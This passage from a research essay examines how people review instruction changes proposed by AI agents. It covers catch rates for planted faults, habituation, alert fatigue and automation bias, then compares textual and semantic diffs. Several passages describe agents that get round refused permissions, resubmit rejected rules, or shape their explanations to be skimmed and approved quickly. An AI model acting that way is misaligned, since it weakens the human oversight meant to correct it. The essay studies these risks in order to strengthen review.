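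Code that looks right but contains a fault is a closer parallel to a badly worded rule. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 attempts (39%).

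Success rates varied widely around that average, depending on the fault. In a billing task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 75% of attempts fixed this. In the hardest task, 8% of attempts succeeded. Beginners resolved 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Most participants who missed the fault had made extra checks. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants made at least one check beyond the required one. In 40, they checked something related to the requirements. This produced evidence of the fault in 35 attempts, and participants recognised it in 30. In the other five, they had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. In most of the remaining misses, participants had rerun a supplied example, asked the agent to check its own work or tested for a different problem.

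In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had resolved the fault. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. After the researchers showed participants their results from the first three tasks, the share of faults resolved rose from 28% to 51%, which may reflect practice as well as the feedback.

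The people in this experiment could run the code and see its output, which a reviewer of instructions usually can't do. But reading one sentence may take less skill than reading a Python function. The range from 8% to 75% suggests that catch rates for instruction changes will also vary greatly with the kind of fault, so a team that tests its reviewers by planting only obvious faults will overestimate how often they catch harmful changes.

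The experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why people caught 14% of bad proposals in one and 60% in another. One plausible reason is that bad proposals were more common in some experiments than in others. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study went too far, and four of the six programming tasks began with faulty code, two of them with a fault that the checks revealed, while Anthropic's testers encountered only one bad command in an entire session. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about which kinds of action they would allow, which may have made them more alert.

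People who expect threats seem to do better still, though the evidence is weak. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players of a browser game about approving agents' commands caught roughly two thirds of the threats over 40,000 plays. The game's author concedes that several prompts left out context players needed. In ordinary use, harmful instruction changes are probably rare and arrive without warning, so reviewers' situation is more like that of Anthropic's testers than that of the game's players.

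### What developers report about their own habits

Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who review code carefully don't always review an agent's actions carefully. Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer who examines every line of new code may therefore still approve a change to the rule file without close review, especially if it arrives as a permission prompt and not as part of the code. Developers who said they inspect diffs reported more care with four of the seven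 types of action, though, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

Respondents who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely. Seventy percent of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly.

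Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners similar questions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and changing an agent's instructions is a kind of write.

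Both surveys record what people believe or are willing to admit about themselves, and the respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample. If half of all reviewers read each request carefully, we would expect far more than 13.6% of Anthropic's testers to have refused a clearly dangerous command. The surveys and the test don't strictly contradict each other, because they covered different groups. But Dissanayake and colleagues found that high confidence was almost as common after a missed fault as after a resolved one, which is a reason to trust the planted tests over the surveys.

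### How much agent-written code gets a human review

Teams that keep their rule files under version control often change them through pull requests, which are proposals to merge edits into the shared copy of a project. Researchers can count how many public pull requests receive a review because there is a record of each one. These counts cover all kinds of code and don't separate out changes to instructions.

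Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI reviewers alone handled more than half of the rest. The study's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

The choice of projects explains much of this, because human involvement was low in them whoever wrote the code. Duma and colleagues also compared pull requests by agents and by people within the same projects. They found that 71% of the agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65% of the human ones, and a person took part in about 30% and 31% respectively.

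The content of those reviews differed more. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests in these projects were commands to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues also count remarks like "lgtm", short for "looks good to me", as human review, so a recorded review may involve no examination at all. A developer can also read an agent's work closely on their own machine and leave no trace on the website.

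Pull requests that no person reviews aren't always merged, either. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people.

Projects have since become more careful about what they merge. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%. Reviewers may also work harder on some AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

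Individual reviewers, however, became more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests during the first seven months of 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell by half. Comments on specific lines were about a fifth less frequent in people's latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), approval of agents' code still rose with reviewers' experience after allowing for the date and the size of the change.

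Individual reviewers can approve more often even as more pull requests receive a review, because whether a pull request is reviewed is separate from how the reviewer decides. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, the reviewers may have been right to approve more often. Neither a high approval rate nor a rising one can show whether they were.

Whether an agent's change counts as independently reviewed depends on how one classifies the developer who started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only person who examined the work in 40% of agents' pull requests, while the author was the only person who did so in 21.5% of human-written ones. Agents' pull requests have a higher rate of independent review than human-written ones if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, but a lower rate if the developer counts as the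 author. In Gemini CLI, Hermes and EvoAgent, the person who approves an instruction change is normally the user whose agent proposed it. If that user counts as the author, the change receives no independent review, even when the user reads every word.

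## Why do reviewers stop looking closely?

Reviewers stop looking closely for at least four reasons. They notice less of a display they have seen many times, they learn to dismiss requests that rarely matter, they rely on a system that is usually right, and they overlook problems that almost never occur. All four could have affected Anthropic's testers, who caught fewer planted commands late in a session than early on. A remedy for one cause may not help with another, or may make it worse, so it matters which one is responsible.

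### Displays people have seen before

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something repeated, and it can happen without them deciding to ignore it. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second showing and fell further after that. According to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), the decline was larger for security warnings than for ordinary software, and attention recovers after a period without warnings.

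A weaker response in the brain need not lead to worse decisions, so members of the same team tested decisions too. For three weeks, 102 students chose apps from an online store and installed them on their own phones. They were told to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card. They first had to pass a quiz on these permissions, and they saw fewer than five permission screens per weekday on average. Even so, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 64%, though it fell less for students whose screens kept changing in appearance. After a break of a day or more, students became more likely to reject risky apps.

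Confusion can't explain the decline, because the students knew what to look for and the words were on the screen. Habituation may be only part of the explanation. The apps were safe, so students who ignored the rule saw nothing bad happen, and some may have concluded that the risk was small. Payment may also make a difference. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 replication of an experiment on habituation to warnings. The replication added a payment and did not reproduce the original result, although it also changed the analysis.

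Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to 25.4 million browser warnings during normal use. Most of the warnings in Google's Chrome concerned SSL, the technology that lets a browser check a website's identity by means of a certificate. Users clicked through the most common fault most often and most quickly:

| Fault in the certificate | Share of Chrome's SSL warnings | Click-through rate | Time to click through about half |
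|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56% | 82% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong site name | 25% | 63% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 18% | 57% | 2.7 seconds |

This pattern fits habituation, but Akhawe and Felt could not tell which warnings were false alarms. They also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people more, because the site used to work.

Measured click-through rates suggest that people still heed many security warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through 70.2% of SSL warnings in Chrome and 33.0% in Firefox, and between 7% and 23% of malware and phishing warnings. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) give a higher figure for SSL warnings in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, where they write that users click through more than 90% of them without reading. They compare these warnings to the approval prompts they found in 15 of 21 agent systems.

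Repeated warnings may account for part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates. Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who leaves one suspect site but visits another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite making the same choices in both.

Requests to approve instruction changes are probably too rare to cause much habituation on their own. But people who get used to ignoring warnings in one context may also ignore them in a similar one, as *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* points out. If an instruction change appears in the same box as command prompts, with the same button, the reviewer may treat it as they have learned to treat hundreds of commands. Designers can reduce this risk by making the request look different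 from command prompts and leaving time between requests.

### Requests that rarely matter

Alert fatigue also grows with repetition, but it depends on how useful the alerts have been. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many overrides are justified, so a high rate doesn't prove that doctors have stopped reading them.

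Ancker and colleagues analysed the records of 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

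A 30% drop in the acceptance rate is enough to cancel out the benefit of an additional reminder. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts an average of 0.6 reminders per visit. With four reminders and a 14% acceptance rate, the average is 0.56.

Researchers disagree about whether clinicians override alerts because there are too many or because too many are irrelevant. The review found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Other research that Ancker and colleagues cite found that overrides became less common after irrelevant alerts were discontinued. Their own results give some support to both explanations but can't separate them, because the study used repeated alerts as a stand-in for uninformative ones and did not check which alerts were useful. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more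 of their reminders, which counts against a simple explanation based on volume. The dispute may matter less to designers, because removing useless alerts also reduces the total number.

Acceptance doesn't always decline as an alert becomes familiar. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no such decline. But a study they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

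Even an important alert can be unwelcome at the wrong time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One had opened a chart for a specific purpose, and responding to an alert about updating the patient's resuscitation status was not a priority at that moment.

When there are too many alerts, people may switch them off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes nursing staff who did so. In that review, 30 of 48 studies found mainly negative effects of alerts. Zhong and colleagues explain that some users of coding agents similarly let every action through, because otherwise they would have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

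Instruction changes could cause the same fatigue. Many edits to skills have no detectable effect, so an agent could easily send a long run of ineffective proposals, and the reviewer would learn that they aren't worth reading. Resubmitting rejected proposals may be worse. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several permission requests, after which the agent found another way to proceed. Similarly, an agent that rewords and resubmits a rejected rule gives the user reason to think that refusing is pointless. It would help if agents made fewer trivial proposals, kept track of refusals and asked between tasks instead of during them.

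### Advice that is usually right

A proposed change is also a recommendation, and automation bias can lead people to respond badly to a machine's recommendations in two ways. They may follow wrong advice, which is an error of commission, or miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out, which is an error of omission.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in a flight simulation with 80 students. Each student steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button when certain events occurred. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong recommendation for six others. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

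Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

Yet the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right a little over 80% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Warning reviewers that an agent makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events on average, compared with 84 for those without it.

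Professionals can be just as susceptible to wrong suggestions from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

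*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among medical experts who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They made their own estimate before they saw the AI's advice. In 560 assessments they switched sides to agree with the advice 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Those 38 harmful switches are 7% of all assessments, including those where the advice was correct, so the figure isn't comparable with the radiologists' results. Making their own estimate first may also have protected the experts. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

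People can also be too suspicious. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A reviewer who did the same would have a high false alarm rate. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, which students without an aid almost never made in Skitka's simulation.

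Differences in how much participants knew and cared probably explain part of the variation between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that did not find the bias used experts doing tasks from their own field. Someone reviewing a change to their own project's rules resembles those experts, unlike someone approving a skill for a job they have never done.

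Direct evidence about advice from language models is more limited, and it is mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. But in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another randomised trial, a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of whether fluent, confident wording makes automation bias worse. The answer would matter a great deal for proposals that an agent explains in its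 own words.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify, and explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations. A reviewer usually can't test an instruction change, so they could accept the addition of "when time allows" just because the reason given for it is plausible. If the product also has an automatic checker for conflicts between rules, the reviewer may assume a change is safe if there is no warning.

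Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so adding a second approver may help little if both approvers rely on the same checker.

Holding people accountable has a mixed record too. In an experiment with airline pilots, the accountability demands that researchers imposed had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

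Relying more on a system over time is not always a mistake. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) divides a tool's effect on the decisions of people who have used it before (τ) into its effect on people using it for the first time (δ) and the difference that earlier use makes (Δ), so that τ = δ + Δ. That difference can be beneficial if people learn to follow the tool when it is likely to be right and resist it when it is likely to be wrong.

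The same approach could show whether approving many instruction changes makes people worse at reviewing them. Researchers would randomly assign some reviewers to judge a planted change as their first proposal and others to judge it as their fiftieth. If the second group caught it less often, reviewing the earlier proposals would be the cause.

### Problems that almost never occur

Even a well-rested reviewer who sees only relevant requests and gets no advice may miss harmful changes because they are rare. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

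Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a related problem in factories and cockpits. Citing vigilance studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for unlikely faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Operators often had to keep a written log to stay attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

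It's unclear how strongly the rarity of bad proposals affects reviewers of instruction changes, because reading a sentence differs from watching a dial. In the experiments on catch rates, people did better where bad proposals were more common, but the tasks differed in other ways too. Skitka's simulation also doesn't separate automation bias from the effect of rarity. Students with the aid rarely had to notice an event themselves, while students without it had to notice all 100, so rarity could explain some of the events that the aided students missed. It doesn't explain the radiologists' errors as easily, because 30% of the later suggestions they saw were wrong.

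Reviewing each proposal quickly can also be sensible. If one change in 100 is harmful and a careful review takes five minutes, a reviewer spends more than eight hours for each harmful change. That is worthwhile for rules governing a production database but probably not for notes about a user's taste in music.

### Remedies that work against each other

Sending reviewers fewer requests eases alert fatigue, but it makes harmful proposals less rare only if the requests removed are less likely to be harmful than the rest. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 instruction changes, ten of them harmful. If a program approves 900 sound, trivial changes without asking the reviewer, the reviewer sees the other 100, and 10% of those are harmful instead of 1%.

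Suppose an automatic checker also rejects nine of the ten harmful changes. The reviewer then sees 91 proposals, one of them harmful, so the rate is back to about 1%. The remaining harmful change is probably subtle, and the reviewer may assume it is safe because it passed the checker. Far less harm gets through, but the reviewer may add little to the checker's work, as happened in Anthropic's test.

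Bad proposals would be less rare if some were planted as tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or more training. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Reviewers might not blame the agent if they know that some changes are planted and find out afterwards which ones were. But planted changes also give reviewers more requests to check, and reviewers might start to dismiss strange proposals as tests.

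Grouping requests involves a similar trade-off. Mitchell and colleagues favour having an agent finish a unit of work before presenting its changes, so that a person can judge related ones side by side. This also gives the reviewer's attention more time to recover between requests. But the clinicians in Ancker's study were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them per visit, and a reviewer might give very little attention to the fortieth proposal in a weekly inbox. A small group of related changes, such as all the edits to one skill, would keep most of the benefit with less of this risk.

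### Reviewers who no longer do the work

Even an attentive reviewer needs to know enough to recognise a bad change. Bainbridge argued that operators gradually lose this kind of knowledge when their work is automated. They learn how a plant behaves by controlling it, and they remember what they use often. Once a computer controls the plant, they get little practice, yet they must still step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they need the most skill. The first generation can draw on what they learned before automation, but their successors may never learn it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

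Suppose an agent has handled a developer's software releases for a year and now proposes removing a step from its release skill. The developer may remember why the step is there if they still do some releases themselves. Otherwise, they may notice only that the list is tidier. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift, which here would mean doing an occasional release by hand.

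Her argument applies only partly to people reviewing instruction changes. Plant operators may have only seconds or minutes to respond, but these reviewers can usually consult the old version or ask a colleague. Some knowledge also doesn't fade without practice, such as users' knowledge of whether they prefer short answers.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, which come faster than anyone can follow. As the user does less of the work, they lose practice and awareness of what is going on, which makes the next judgement harder. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design for people's limited attention, and organisations to schedule breaks, rotate tasks and have staff regularly work without AI. They also want to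 separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval, which is difficult when users approve changes to their own agents.

Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research and report no new experiment. Some of their evidence only weakly supports the claim of lasting harm, such as people's own accounts of losing focus and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. That reply is less convincing for instruction changes that wait in an inbox.

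They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Salerno and colleagues likewise caution that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust.

Something similar might happen without retraining if an agent can edit its own instructions. The agent could notice that the user approves short explanations faster and save a note to keep them short, which would give the user less to judge next time. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer shows more signs of fatigue. For instruction changes, a team could start by comparing the length of the agent's explanations with the time reviewers spend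 on them.

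## Should a reviewer see the changed words or the changed meaning?

A reviewer probably needs to see both the changed words and the changed meaning. A textual diff shows every word that changed but leaves the reviewer to work out the effect. A semantic diff lists the rules that an edit adds, drops, weakens or brings into conflict. However, a language model usually compiles that list, and it can miss changes that reviewers then don't look for.

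Suppose an agent that handles refunds for an online shop proposes a tidier version of its rule file:

| Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|
| A small refund is $50 or less. | A small refund is $500 or less. |
| The agent must check the order number before paying a refund. | The agent should check the order number before paying a refund. |
| Refunds over $200 need a manager's approval. | (merged into the next rule) |
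| Log every refund with the reason for it. | Log every refund with the reason for it and any manager's approval. |
| Ask for a receipt unless the refund is small. | Ask for a receipt unless the refund is small. |

A customer then asks for a $450 refund. Under the old rules, the agent has to check the order number, get a manager's approval and ask for a receipt. The new rules require none of these. The order check is now only recommended, $450 counts as a small refund, and the agent logs a manager's approval if there is one.

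### How a textual diff works

Programs that compare two texts usually look for their longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of lines, words or characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if others come in between. The programs treat anything outside the series as removed if it comes from the old text and as added if it comes from the new one.

Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest series shared by the first i items of the old text and the first j items of the new one. It is 0 if i or j is 0. Otherwise:

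- if item i of the old text is the same as item j of the new text, L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1
- if they differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1)

The program fills in a table of these values and works backwards from the last one to recover the series. If the texts have m and n items and the series has L, the diff contains m + n − 2L removals and additions.

The two refund files have five and four lines and share only the rule about receipts. A line-by-line diff therefore has seven entries, four lines removed and three added, and marks almost the whole file as changed. A word-by-word diff is much easier to read. The files have 42 and 39 words and share 33, which leaves 15 words removed or added. "Must" becomes "should", "$50" becomes "$500", the sentence about approvals disappears, and "and any manager's approval" appears at the end of the logging rule.

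Applying a diff's removals and additions to the old file produces exactly the new file. The diff therefore includes every changed character, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the agent's account of what it did. But the reviewer sees every change only if the display shows the whole diff, and Hermes shortens its diffs on messaging apps. A diff also covers only the files compared. In the July Grok incident, program code put old lines back into the prompt, so a comparison of the prompt files would not have shown them.

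### What the reader still has to work out

The reviewer can see that "must" has become "should". As with "when time allows", they only have to realise that the agent may now skip the check.

The lost approval rule is easier to overlook. The diff marks the $200 sentence as removed, but the words "manager's approval" reappear a line later as an addition. Someone skimming may think the rule has moved, because an ordinary diff shows a real move the same way. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) avoids this confusion by converting each version of a system prompt into a tree of sections, paragraphs and list items. A program can then label an item as moved if its content is the same but its position differs. This method also works better when a prompt has been reformatted, because a line-by-line diff can mark text as changed when only the layout is different.

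The new definition adds a single zero. It mainly affects the receipt rule, which the diff doesn't mark because its wording hasn't changed. Many displays show only a few lines around each change, so in a long file the receipt rule might not be on the screen. The median rule file in Chakrabarti's sample had 39 instructions, so a reviewer would have to compare each changed rule with 38 others. Vaithilingam and colleagues found that carefully searching a list of only 30 to 65 entries for everything one new entry contradicted could easily take ten minutes.

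In their preprint, Vaithilingam and colleagues attribute this limitation to the purpose of a diff, which is to take the new document as given and show how it differs from the old one. Someone updating an agent's memory also needs to know which other entries the change affects and whether those should change too.

### How a semantic diff works

A semantic diff does some of this work for the reader. A program splits both versions into rules, matches old rules with new ones, classifies each change and searches the rest of the file for conflicts. For the refund agent, a good semantic diff would contain the entries in the right-hand column:

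| Rule | Textual diff | Semantic diff |
|---|---|---|
| Order check | "must" replaced by "should" | Requirement weakened to a recommendation |
| Approval | One sentence removed, four words added to another rule | Approval for refunds over $200 no longer required |
| Definition | "$50" replaced by "$500" | "Small refund" now includes amounts from $50 to $500 |
| Receipts | No change | Refunds from $50 to $500 no longer need a receipt |

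Splitting instructions is simple when each rule has its own line, but harder when a paragraph contains a rule, an exception and a reason. Mason divided Claude Code's 1,490-line system prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each one by topic and as a mandate, a prohibition, guidance or information. Labels like these would reveal the change to the order check, because it turns a mandate into guidance.

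*SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches old and new rules without a language model. Its program, which improves prompts automatically, compares two rules as strings of characters and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. An identical rule counts as copied. A rule that scores above 0.55 against an old one normally counts as a refinement of it, and a rule that resembles two old rules can count as a merger. The program labels the remaining rules as added or dropped.

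This method gives the same result every time, but its labels show little about meaning. The old and new order checks score about 0.94 and the two definitions about 0.98, so both changes would count as refinements, the same label a corrected typo would get. The receipt rule would count as copied, even though it now lets through refunds ten times as large.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, use a language model to classify changes. TextReg also improves prompts by rewriting them repeatedly, and its semantic diff is there to keep the prompt from filling up with narrow rules. After a rewrite, the model receives the old prompt, the new prompt, the examples behind the change and a record of how often similar rules have come up before. It lists the rules that changed and assigns each change to one of three classes:

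- **GENERALIZED_RULE** is a broadly applicable principle that isn't tied to particular names or numbers and has some evidence behind it, such as having come up repeatedly.
- **CASE_PATCH** is a fix for a single example. The model uses this class unless it has clear evidence for the first one.
- **STYLE_ONLY** is a change in wording or format that doesn't affect behaviour.

The model also judges whether the whole prompt has become more specific, less specific or neither. If the prompt has become more specific, the next rewrite comes with guidance to broaden or remove the narrow rules.

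These classes suit a prompt optimiser better than an approval step. The refund agent's owner wants to know whether a rule has become weaker, and none of the three classes indicates that. A model could reasonably label the new $500 limit as a CASE_PATCH because it contains a specific number. It could also mislabel the change from "must" to "should" as STYLE_ONLY, and a display that hid stylistic changes would then hide it. TextReg also instructs the model not to judge whether the new rules are correct, but in an approval step that would be the reviewer's job anyway.

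Fu and colleagues measured whether TextReg produces better prompts, but not whether its labels are right. When they removed the stage containing the semantic diff, prompts did worse on unfamiliar problems on all four models tested. That stage also monitors the prompt's length, so the labels may not explain the whole drop. Replacing GPT-4o with a much smaller model at this stage made little difference, and on one task the results improved. An optimiser can probably tolerate some wrong labels because it tests each new prompt before keeping it, but a reviewer may have no such test.

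Labels that give the direction of a change would be more useful for approval. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) examines edits to the rules that computer security systems use to flag suspicious events in logs. A language model labelled these edits "broader", "narrower", "mixed" or "unclear". "Broader" would describe the refund agent's new definition well. But the direction of an edit is easier to establish for a detection rule, which consists of formal conditions, than for a sentence about what an agent "should" do.

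### Searching the rest of the file

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists contradictory instructions among the common mistakes in coding agents' rule files. A thorough search for them quickly becomes a lot of work. Testing every pair of Mason's 56 blocks for five kinds of fault would take about 15,680 checks. Mason narrowed the search to 100 to 200 relevant pairs, mainly by comparing only blocks that cover the same topic.

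The analysis of Claude Code's prompt found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions. For example, one instruction told the agent to "ALWAYS use" its to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving code told it never to. Mason estimates that a program could find 20 of the 21 problems without a language model. This isn't a measured catch rate, because Mason labelled the problems by hand. Such a program would also find only the types of fault that someone had written a check for.

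The refund file would pass a check for contradictions because the new rules are consistent with each other. But the edit still affects the receipt rule, which depends on a definition that changed. A semantic diff therefore has to identify the rules an edit affects as well as those it contradicts.

SemanticCommit, a system by Vaithilingam and colleagues, goes some way towards this. Before any edit, it extracts the people, things and ideas mentioned in each entry of a list and links them in a knowledge graph, a network that connects related entries. When someone adds or changes an entry, the system retrieves the entries most closely connected to it, ranking them with a version of PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. GPT-4o then classifies each retrieved entry as a direct conflict, an ambiguous one or no conflict. The interface highlights direct conflicts in red and ambiguous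 ones in pink, and the user can point at an entry to read the model's reason.

The system can find related entries that share no words with the change. In one example, an investment agent's memory gained an entry about the user's enthusiasm for cryptocurrency. SemanticCommit flagged an older entry saying that the user liked Warren Buffett's investment strategies, because Buffett avoids cryptocurrencies, which the researchers hadn't known. The system would probably retrieve the refund agent's receipt rule, since it concerns small refunds, but GPT-4o might then classify it as not conflicting with the new definition.

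Vaithilingam and colleagues tested the system on two game design documents, a fictional student's financial memory, and a set of rules for a coding agent. They prepared 78 changes and identified the conflicts by hand. They also tried two simpler methods. In one, the model received the whole list and classified every entry. In the other, adapted from a writing tool called InkSync, the model chose what to replace and wrote the replacements directly.

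SemanticCommit's recall (the share of real conflicts it flagged) was 1.6 times the whole-list method's and 2.2 times InkSync's. Its precision (the share of flagged entries that really were in conflict) was about the same as InkSync's, but the whole-list method's was 1.6 times higher. SemanticCommit and the whole-list method scored the same on a standard measure that combines recall and precision.

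Recall can't exceed 100%, so the whole-list method must have missed more than a third of the conflicts and InkSync more than half. Pasting a rule file into a chatbot and asking whether a new line contradicts anything is therefore a weak check, at least with a model as old as GPT-4o. The comparison depends on the researchers' view of what counts as a conflict, and people often disagree about that.

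The researchers deliberately accepted lower precision because people who tried early versions regarded a missed conflict as catastrophic and a false one as something they could skim past. That tradeoff makes sense for someone who updates a list now and then. But if an agent proposed changes every day, frequent false conflicts could cause the same alert fatigue that irrelevant reminders cause in doctors.

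### What twelve people did with it

Twelve people tried both SemanticCommit and ChatGPT Canvas, in which users can edit a document themselves or ask a chatbot to edit it. They had 15 minutes with each tool to fit three new pieces of information into a list of 30 entries. One list was a game design document and the other was an AI agent's memory of a user.

Half of the participants always began by having SemanticCommit highlight possible conflicts without changing anything. Software engineers call this impact analysis, which means finding out what a change will affect before making it. Five others always asked for the changes first and then reviewed them. In Canvas, most participants mainly asked the chatbot to revise the whole document.

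| Average per task | SemanticCommit | Canvas |
|---|---|---|
| All edits, by the participant or the AI | 5.83 | 3.5 |
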